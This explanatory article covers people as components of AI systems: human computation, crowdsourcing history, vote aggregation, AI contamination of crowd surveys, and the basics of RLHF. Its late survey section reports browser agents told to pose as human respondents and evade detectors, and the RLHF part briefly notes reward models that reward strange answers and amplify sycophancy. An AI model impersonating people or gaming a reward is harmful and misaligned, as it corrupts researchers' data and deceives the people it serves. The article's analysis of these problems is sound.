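# People as components in the training and reasoning of AI systems

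## What it means to use a person as a component of an AI system

Many AI systems use people for particular steps of their work. For example, a coding program may be asked to build a daily sales report without being told which time zone defines a business day. It pauses and sends the question to the person who assigned the job. The person names a time zone, and the program uses it to group the sales and finish the report. The question comes from an example in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026).

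While answering a request from an AI system, a person performs one defined step in a process that software runs. That person is a human component, and each request to them is a query. A query requires money or somebody's time, and the answer takes a while to arrive and may be wrong.

The general method has an older name, human computation, in which a program assigns certain steps to people and uses their answers as data. The modern usage goes back to a 2005 dissertation by the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, who wanted to apply "human processing power" to problems that computers could not yet solve. In 2011, Quinn and Bederson's *Human Computation* reduced the definitions then in circulation to two conditions: the problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct what the people do. The second condition decides most cases. It excludes Wikipedia, whose editors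 choose which articles to write. It also excludes PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, because people made those links for their own reasons, in some cases before the ranking program existed.

The first condition fits the sales report poorly. If the choice of time zone exists only in a manager's head, a more capable computer will not find it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a request to book a flight to London, where the budget and departure time have to come from the traveller, however capable the software is. Better models will therefore replace some human components but not others. Sometimes the law also requires a person to make a judgement that a machine could have made, and progress in AI does not change that requirement.

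The software on the other side of these exchanges is now usually a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by picking one and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure changes these numbers a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. Afterwards, the numbers normally stay fixed while people use the model, a period known as run time.

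A reward is a score for an output or an action, and training on rewards makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a person's opinion. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so some of the text it writes triggers a web search, a purchase or an edit to a file. The model then receives the result as text and produces the next step.

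### The roles a person can fill

During training, a person can work as a labeller, a demonstrator or a judge. A labeller attaches the right answer to an example, such as "fracture" to an X-ray. A demonstrator carries out the whole task so that the model can imitate it. A judge scores or ranks the model's outputs, which is often easier than producing them. Training uses all of this work to adjust the model's parameters, which affect every later output. The model therefore also learns mistakes that many labellers share.

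At run time, a person can be a source of answers, like the manager with the time zone or the remote assistants who help driverless cars. A person can also be a voter, whose opinion the system combines with those of other people or models. Some people do physical tasks that software cannot, such as going to an address and taking a photograph. By default, this work affects only the case at hand.

Whether a person remains a component of the system depends on what the operator does with the records of their work. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Prakash and Mathewson, 2020) describes Calendar.help, a service that arranges meetings by email. At first, human experts did all the scheduling. The developers then moved some tasks to online crowd workers and later automated a few. They expected to rely on people less as data accumulated, so the people arranging meetings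 were in effect also helping to automate their own work.

People's answers at run time can also change the system around a model without changing the model itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or passes the question to an expert. The experts' replies don't update the model, but the system uses them to learn how far to rely on it at each level of confidence, and this affects which questions later go to an expert.

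### The person as an oracle

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute, includes a model called an oracle machine. At certain points, this kind of program writes down a question, and an outside source, the oracle, replaces it with an answer. The programmer decides when the program consults the oracle and what happens after each answer, but does not specify how the oracle reaches it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) puts a person in the oracle's place, without assuming that the person is right or even consistent over time.

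Their most useful idea is the "real query". A query is real only if different answers to it leave different sets of outputs possible. A program that asks for a user's opinion and then does the same thing regardless of the answer has not made a real query.

If the program makes no real queries to the person, the person can only watch it or stop it. If it makes exactly one, at the end, the person's answer becomes the output. In the most demanding arrangement, the program consults the person repeatedly, with no limit set in advance, and earlier answers shape later questions. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver who only watches gets one route and can take it or ignore it. A driver who is asked one question at the end picks from a list of routes with labels such as fastest or most fuel-efficient. A planner that keeps consulting the driver might start from the driver's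 wish to visit a sibling, ask when, with whom and with what luggage, and end up recommending the train.

A watcher can prevent a bad result, if there is time, but cannot supply a good one. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with an employee at the wheel, struck and killed a pedestrian. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Chiodo and colleagues class this driver as a watcher. The driver could brake or steer but could not tell the software that the object ahead was a person crossing the road.

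A person who is asked one final question can overrule the machine, but only with what the machine passes along. If the best route isn't on the machine's list, the person can't choose it. The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 shows how little information a single handover can contain. The cathedral's detection system detected the fire, but the message it sent to the monitoring office was "fire", without an exact location. An employee on the third day of the job phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour went by before anyone called the fire brigade.

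A person's final decision can also become a formality. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice treated the scores of SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, as automated decisions, even though a person could still act on them afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as a case where people relied so heavily on the score that their role had reverted to only watching the system.

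Repeated consultation lets the person correct the program before an early error spreads. It also makes big choices manageable, because twenty yes-or-no questions can separate about a million options, far too many for anyone to read through. Chiodo and colleagues favour it for reasons like these and want the law to push developers towards it. Their case rests on theory and a handful of failures, and they ran no trial comparing the arrangements. They concede that long sessions tire people, that biases accumulate over many answers, and that it becomes harder to establish whose decision caused a failure.

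Research on AI debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, also uses the oracle picture. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as an oracle that gives one fixed yes or no answer to each question. It aims to settle hard problems with few queries. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lets the answer vary each time a question is asked, with every reply independent of the others.

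If people are right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a system can repeat a question many times and trust the majority, but assuming independence is optimistic. Kamar's 2016 review, *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, reports that statistical models can correct the errors of crowd workers who go wrong independently. The same models may fail when something about the task misleads a whole group in the same direction.

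### When a question is worth its price

Unlike an oracle in mathematics, people take time to answer and their answers cost money, so a system needs a rule for when to ask them. In decision theory, the rule is to ask if the expected improvement in the outcome is worth more than the time and money spent on asking.

Suppose an agent that acts without asking a person has a 20% chance of making a 100-dollar mistake, and asking first would cut the chance to 5%. The expected loss falls from 20 dollars to 5, so the question is worth up to 15 dollars. If the person's time costs 4 dollars, the agent should ask. A follow-up question that cut the risk from 5% to 3% would be worth only 2 dollars, so the agent should skip it at the same price. The risks after asking already account for the person's errors. If a less reliable person's answer cut the risk only to 15%, the first question would be worth 5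 dollars.

Dong and colleagues extend the rule to cases with many possible answers. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and calculates the expected utility of its best action now. For each question it could ask, it updates those probabilities for every possible reply and finds the expected utility of the best action after that reply. It then averages these utilities, weighting each by the likelihood of the reply. The question's value is that average minus the expected utility of acting now. The agent subtracts the penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the largest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts without asking. Under this rule, a question has no value if none of the possible replies would change the action, however unsure the agent is about the answer.

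Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind today's models. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its weakness is that the language model estimates the probabilities itself. If the model is confident in a wrong guess about what the user wants, it will calculate that asking is pointless.

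Choosing queries well can greatly reduce the human work needed. In the science project Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify images of galaxies and other objects in the sky. Kamar describes a system that weighed the expected value of one more volunteer's opinion against the cost of getting it. It reached the original project's highest accuracy with 47% of the workers.

### Delay and limited attention

The figure of 15 dollars applies only if the answer arrives while it can still help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by removing a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it at set points in the agent's work. In one group of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal solved 40%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Supplying the goal after 10% of the work raised the rate to 78%,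 nearly the 80% that agents reached with full instructions from the start. Supplying it after 30% of the work gave a rate of only 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped. Details about input data, such as which source to use, kept some value until about the halfway point. The samples were small and the models are about a year old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Delay should still reduce the value of an answer in newer models, because a late answer cannot undo the steps that an agent has already built on a wrong guess.

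Some systems avoid the delay by asking people in advance. Bolt, another of Prakash and Mathewson's examples, predicts which situations it will probably reach and collects crowd workers' answers for them, so that a reply is ready when one of those situations comes up. This means paying for some answers that are never used.

Limited expert capacity raises the cost of asking. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a system should consult the expert only when the expected cost of its model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay to later queries. In the dollar example, suppose the expert's time costs 4 dollars and the query holds up six others at 2 dollars each. Asking then costs 16 dollars, so the agent should accept its 20% risk. If the queue is empty, asking costs only 4 dollars and the agent should ask.

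The system learns whether the model was right only when an expert checks. If it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it stops consulting the expert and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm starts with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and consults the expert more at first.

Using a person as a component is more complicated when several agents share that person. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing detail in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If only these two tasks are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a task C that only the person can resolve is also waiting, the person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed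 and leave the person free for C. No priority score calculated for each task separately gives the right order in both cases. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three common rules. They assumed that every human answer is correct.

That assumption becomes less safe as the person gets tired. Chiodo and colleagues cite a study of radiologists whose readings of prostate scans grew more pessimistic later in the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this effect in its rule for deferring to a person. It models the person's accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done, and it sets upper and lower limits on their workload. A query can therefore make the person's next answer worse, as well as taking up their time.

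### Component or person in charge

According to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), whether a person is a component of an AI system or a user of it depends on who makes the decision. A video recommender may take corrections from people, but the software chooses what to show. In the paper's medical example, a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury, the software points out that the patient has diabetes, and the physician decides whether to change the prescription. Few people would call this physician a component of the software, even though they exchange information. Without the software, the physician would still be treating the patient. The paper recommends testing the two kinds of system differently, because the software's accuracy reveals little about whether the physician's patients do better.

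Whether a person counts as a component depends on how much of the work one looks at. Software can run a narrow job, such as checking for drug interactions, with occasional human help, but that job is part of a diagnosis that a doctor runs. The person with the sales report is both in charge and a component, since they set the task and can cancel it, but also supply the missing time zone when the program prompts them.

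A person's authority over an AI system can also weaken without anyone giving it up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it acts. In 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests and argued that such review can become a habit. Anthropic was defending a decision to rely on the requests less, and it granted that most of them probably concerned safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. The percentage alone therefore doesn't distinguish careful users from those who approve requests without reading them. Users who don't read the requests still have the power to refuse, but they are unlikely to catch a dangerous command.

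## Crowd workers as steps in a program

People can answer a program's queries while doing something else. In the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, a website paired two strangers and showed them the same picture. Each player typed words that the other could not see, and the pair scored when both had typed the same one. Because the players could not coordinate their guesses, the easiest way to match was to describe the picture, so the game kept each matching word as a label. Once enough pairs had agreed on "dog" for a picture, the game banned that word for it, and later pairs had to find less obvious ones. In about four months, 13,630 unpaid players produced some 1.27 million labels. Search engines could use such labels to find pictures, and developers could use them to train software that recognises objects.

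Von Ahn's next system, reCAPTCHA, collected work from people who only wanted to get into a website. A CAPTCHA is a test, usually some distorted text, that a site uses to keep out automated programs. reCAPTCHA showed each visitor two words, one with a known answer and one that text-recognition software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. If the visitor typed the known word correctly, they passed the test, and their reading of the other word counted as one vote. A recognition program's guess counted as half a vote, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 votes. In 2008 von Ahn and his co-authors reported in *Science* that visitors had transcribed more than 440 million words with over 99% accuracy. The transcriptions went into digital archives of old books and of *The New York Times*.

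### A person behind a function call

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, paid workers cash, so its customers could ask for almost anything. Tasks did not have to be fun, as in a labelling game, or take only seconds, as in a security check. The service was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside. IEEE Spectrum traces it to a method Amazon used internally to spread work across many people when it was easy for them but hard to automate. Customers posted tasks with a price, often a few cents, and workers accepted and completed them online. They captioned images, transcribed audio, filled in surveys and labelled examples for training AI models. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers once signed up.

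Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "human intelligence through an API". An API is a set of commands through which one program uses the services of another. A programmer could write a function that sent a question to a stranger and returned the reply, much as a square root function returns a number. But computing a square root is free and almost instant, while a typical task on Mechanical Turk cost 1 to 10 cents and took between 30 seconds and an hour. A program that asked many questions in sequence could run for days, and if the computer crashed partway through, the programmer lost answers they had already paid for.

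TurKit, a programming toolkit from MIT, solved this by storing every human answer in a database. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that collects ideas for what to see in New York and then sorts them by having workers vote on which of two ideas is better. Suppose the program has paid for 40 comparisons and needs a 41st. It posts the task and, because nobody has answered yet, stops. TurKit later reruns the program from its first line, taking the 40 earlier answers from the database at no charge. If the 41st answer has arrived, TurKit stores it too, and the program moves on to the next comparison.

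TurKit can reuse stored answers only if every run reaches the same questions in the same order. It therefore has to store random choices as well, which some early users did not realise. In return, a programmer can write half a program, look at people's answers, and then write the rest without paying for the first half's answers again.

Little and colleagues reported on 20 of these programs, which together collected 29,731 answers for $364.85, or about 1.2 cents each. For tasks that paid 1 cent, the first answer took 4 minutes on average. Rerunning the largest program, which had 956 separate tasks, took 10.6 seconds, and 99% of the waits for a person were longer. Restarting from the top therefore added little to the time spent waiting for people. The approach fails for programs that never end, because the list of stored answers keeps growing and each rerun takes longer.

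Some of the programs had workers build on each other's answers. In one, a worker described a photograph of lightning, another tried to improve the description, and five others voted on whether to keep the change. A version that praised the picture as a "wonderful capture of the nature" got one vote out of five, and the program discarded it. In another test, workers took turns deciphering a badly blurred passage, and after twelve rounds they had only one word wrong. Little and colleagues also saw that poor guesses by an early worker could mislead later ones.

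### Find, fix and verify

Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word first presented in 2010, used TurKit to let a writer call on Mechanical Turk workers for editing. Its developers found that roughly 30% of the results were poor when workers had an open-ended job such as proofreading a paragraph. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2015) describes two habits behind these poor results. Some workers did the least that would get them paid. In a paragraph full of mistakes, one corrected a single misspelling, which was the only word that a web browser would have underlined. Others did far too much, like the worker who replaced "dominant" with a list of ten synonyms. Workers also added errors, and one edit changed a description of *Of Mice and Men* from a novel to a film.

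Find-Fix-Verify splits the job among three groups of people. To shorten a paragraph, the program first asks about ten workers to each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. It keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked. Next, three to five other workers rewrite each of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked passage. Finally, three to five new workers vote to remove rewrites that contain mistakes or change the meaning. Nobody who rewrote part of a paragraph may vote on that paragraph.

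Separating finding from fixing matters because a worker who does both will pick the easiest error. When the program assigns the passage, even a lazy worker has to deal with a hard one. The separation also lets the program group competing solutions to the same problem and offer them to the writer as a menu.

In a test on five texts, the workers cut each text to between 78% and 90% of its original length. Each text took between 158 and 362 workers. They were paid 8 cents for finding, 5 cents for fixing and 4 cents for verifying, for a total of about $1.42 per paragraph. The median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes across the three stages, while the work itself took just under 2 minutes. One technical text had delays of 2 to 8 hours per paragraph.

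To test proofreading, Bernstein and colleagues marked 49 errors in five other texts. The crowd found 33 of them, Word's grammar checker found 15, and the two together found 40. The crowd fixed 29 of the 33 errors it found, even though 28 of the 62 corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical. People seemed better at judging a correction than at writing one. The crowd also caught a mistake in the Soylent paper that eight authors, six reviewers and Word had missed.

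The test covered only five texts, and writers had to pay about $3.40 to have a paragraph proofread. In a commentary on the paper, Kittur (2015) described a harder problem. Find-Fix-Verify suits edits that stand alone, but quality can suffer when a change in one place requires a change in another. Delays proved easier to reduce, and Kittur noted that other researchers had already cut recruitment from minutes to seconds, for example by paying workers to remain on call.

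### Which workers to believe

An aggregation rule turns several people's answers into one. The simplest is to ask several workers the same question and take the majority answer. If each worker is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) credits a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues with showing that pooled judgements from non-experts can match expert quality on language tasks. Researchers then widely adopted the method to build training data.

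Extra votes cost money, so it makes sense to buy them only when workers disagree. TurKit's voting function collects three votes, then adds one at a time until an option has three. The outcome is the same as in a best-of-five vote. If workers answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the function needs 3.6 votes on average instead of five, which saves more than a quarter of the cost.

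A requester can also mix in test questions with known answers and drop the workers who get them wrong. reCAPTCHA used a known word to test every visitor. Test questions work well for labels and votes, but Bernstein and colleagues found them less useful for open-ended work, because there are many good ways to rewrite a sentence. The requester also pays for answers that are already known.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's reliability without any known answers. They applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. Suppose the same five workers have each said whether 100 photographs show a bird. The method goes as follows:

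1. Take the majority answer for each photograph as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each worker with the provisional truth, and estimate how often they say "bird" when there is one and how often they say it when there isn't.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of a bird in each photograph, so that reliable workers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers settle.

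A worker who answers "bird" every time has no influence, because that answer is equally likely whether or not there is a bird. The method can still use answers from a worker who has mixed up the two buttons, because it in effect reverses them.

The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose one worker who is right 90% of the time says yes, while two workers who are right 60% of the time say no. The first worker is nine times as likely to say yes when yes is correct as when it is wrong (0.9 against 0.1), so this vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9. Each no divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If yes and no were equally likely before the votes, the odds of yes are now 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or 80%. Six of the less accurate workers would have to say no to outvote the first worker.

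The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one photograph in ten shows a bird, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same three votes give odds of 4 to 9 for yes, or a probability of 31%. The calculation also assumes that the workers' errors are independent. If most of the workers mistake a bat for a bird, the provisional truth is wrong from the start, and the method will rate the few who got it right as less accurate.

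### When to collect another vote

CrowdSynth, the 2012 system mentioned earlier, determined when to get another Galaxy Zoo volunteer's vote on an image. It combined the volunteers' votes with a label predicted from 453 measurements that vision software had already extracted from the image. CrowdSynth learned from past data how reliable these predicted labels were and how accurate each volunteer was.

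The usual rule for when to ask can make a program stop too early if it considers only the next vote. Suppose the software puts the probability that a galaxy is a spiral at 80%, or 4 to 1, and volunteers are right 70% of the time. The next vote can't change the label, because even a vote against "spiral" would only lower the odds to 1.7 to 1, so the program would assign that vote no value and stop asking. But two votes against would lower the odds to 0.7 to 1 and change the label.

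Considering longer sequences takes a lot of computation, because ten more yes-or-no votes can arrive in 1,024 different sequences. CrowdSynth therefore sampled possible futures at random instead of working through all of them. It matched the project's original accuracy with 47% of the workers. Kamar, who led the work, reports that on a fixed budget its gains were 2.4 times those from assigning volunteers to images at random. A later version, CrowdExplorer, could learn about its workers as it ran, without past data.

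Galaxy Zoo cannot attract more votes by paying more, and most volunteers contribute only a little. Kamar and other researchers therefore trained a model to predict when a volunteer was about to leave. In live trials, messages telling volunteers how helpful their contributions were led them to do significantly more work if sent when the model predicted they were about to leave.

### Workers who ask a language model

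All these methods assume that the person who accepts a task also does it. A worker can now paste the question into a language model and submit its reply. The requester then pays human rates and waits for a person, but gets an answer they could have gotten directly from the model.

Repeated labels offer little protection when workers paste in answers from the same model. If three workers submit the same model's answer and the model is right 80% of the time, the weighted vote counts their answers as three independent judgments and puts the odds that the answer is correct at 64 to 1, when the true odds are still 4 to 1. Dawid and Skene's method can make this overconfidence worse, because workers who copy the same source agree with each other and so look reliable.

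Estimates of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks vary widely. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of workers did so for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk in 2023. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that, in research the same group published in 2025, up to 24% of workers used a model even after being asked not to. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to one third in crowd tasks with a lot of writing.

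*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a five-minute survey about drones, run in July and August 2025 on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academic researchers. Xu and Malkin flagged respondents who admitted to using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, such as copying a survey question and then pasting in a long text. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

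Each group had only about 50 people, but sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and their test cannot distinguish people who had a model write the answer from people who had it correct their grammar. Nobody on Prolific shared closely related internet addresses, but about 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents did. Some of those respondents may have been working together, or may have been one person with several accounts. The 83.7% is therefore better evidence about Mechanical Turk in 2025 than about the habits of crowd workers in general.

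The flagged answers were longer and more similar to one another than the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other 153 did. The flagged group also did worse on a simple reading question that current models answer easily: 67% answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

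Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about generative AI between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed text written by a model. Nearly two thirds of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a warning sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, flagged respondents were if anything slower, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6 for the others. Nine of the 155 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used generative AI to fill it in.

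### Countermeasures and the end of Mechanical Turk

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Prolific, the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting but estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents still used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. They advise researchers to allow pasting and record it, because pasting is good evidence of AI use and blocking it mostly changes how people cheat.

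AI agents that control a web browser can complete a whole survey without a person copying and pasting text. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on a drone survey. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude agent completed some versions but refused all 30 times when the survey asked respondents not to use AI. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often.

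Someone who wants to cheat can choose an agent that is more likely to comply. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, told nine agents to pose as people, and all nine completed a survey. Three ran locally on a computer with a high-end graphics card, at no cost per survey beyond the electricity. No single check reliably caught all of the agents. The agents differed most clearly from people in their written answers, but this was a difference between group averages, and a researcher has to judge one respondent at a time. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

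People disagree about how many such agents are already answering surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) ran a set of detection tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, considers the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers actually use. Prolific verifies its participants' identities, and in February 2026 it launched a check for automated behaviour. If an agent gets through, Prolific refunds researchers twice the cost of the response.

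In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's authenticity checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific was testing its own product and chose the five agents itself, so the result is weak evidence that the checker would catch an agent built to evade it.

Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed permanently on September 30. Two other Amazon services, for labelling data and for human review of AI outputs, lost access to its workers the same day. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that the notice on its website mentioned only an "assessment". Complaints about the quality of its data predate language models by many years,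 so language models may not explain the closure. Of the 100 experienced researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 47 had used Mechanical Turk.

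## Human preferences as the training signal for language models

A requester can check a crowd worker's label for whether a photograph shows a bird. A reply to a customer's complaint is harder to judge because there may be no right answer to check it against, and nobody knows how to write a program that scores it. People can usually still say which of two replies they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects many such preferences and uses them to train a model to produce outputs that people would choose.

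The method has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, the text that a user submits, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developers train a reward model on these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

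The reward model saves people's time. The third step needs scores for far more answers than a developer could pay people to read.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, while training needs numbers. Most developers connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these chances the same. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other in much the same way.

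The developers fit the reward model by giving it a penalty for each rater's choice, which is larger the less likely the model rated that choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty.

The third step needs its limit on drift because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text that raters compared. Without the limit, training can find strange answers that score highly but that no rater would choose. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the standard result that this training, if it works perfectly, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If only two answers are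 possible, both equally likely at first, and their rewards differ by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring one rises to 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

### Backflips and Atari games

RLHF worked for simulated robots and video games before developers applied it to language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people could recognise but not easily demonstrate or define. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. When modelling these choices, the researchers assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious.

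On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training, in which the program sees its actual score. Human comparisons were typically between half as useful and just as useful as error-free ones generated from the score. On one task, people's comparisons were more useful than the generated ones because they were told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

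Training on the seven Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons per game, with mixed results. In Enduro, a racing game, raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the program learned more than it did from the game's own points. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, although nobody had a formula for a backflip. Members of the research team made the comparisons in less than an hour.

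The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Comparisons collected during training let raters correct behaviour that had not existed at the start. The team also tried sending raters the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, as a crude substitute for calculating how useful each comparison would be. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

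### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to continue text from the internet, and it often continued an instruction instead of following it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers before any training with rewards began.

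For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves reading time because ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. The full set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The last step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of language skills, but Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's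 original training text into the training. The final training stage for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The people who judged the results were mostly the people whose preferences had trained the model. To check whether this overlap affected the results, OpenAI hired new raters from the same companies, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models also predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as accurately as those of raters in it (70% compared with 72%).

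Those percentages are close to the 73% rate at which pairs of training raters agreed with each other. If every comparison were equally contentious, that rate would mean about 84% of raters chose the more popular answer. But most comparisons went to only one contractor, to save money, so the data usually could not show which ones raters disagreed about.

### One reward for many people

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. Each rater only says which answer is better, so the reward model has to predict a 60% chance that a rater picks A. It does this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority didn't care much, or if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time.

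The lost information can reverse the decision. If 60 of 100 people value A 1 point more than B, and the other 40 value B 5 points more than A, choosing A adds 60 points in total and choosing B adds 200. The reward model still scores A higher. If the two answers start out equally likely, training raises A's probability to 60% when β is 1 and to 88% when β is 5.

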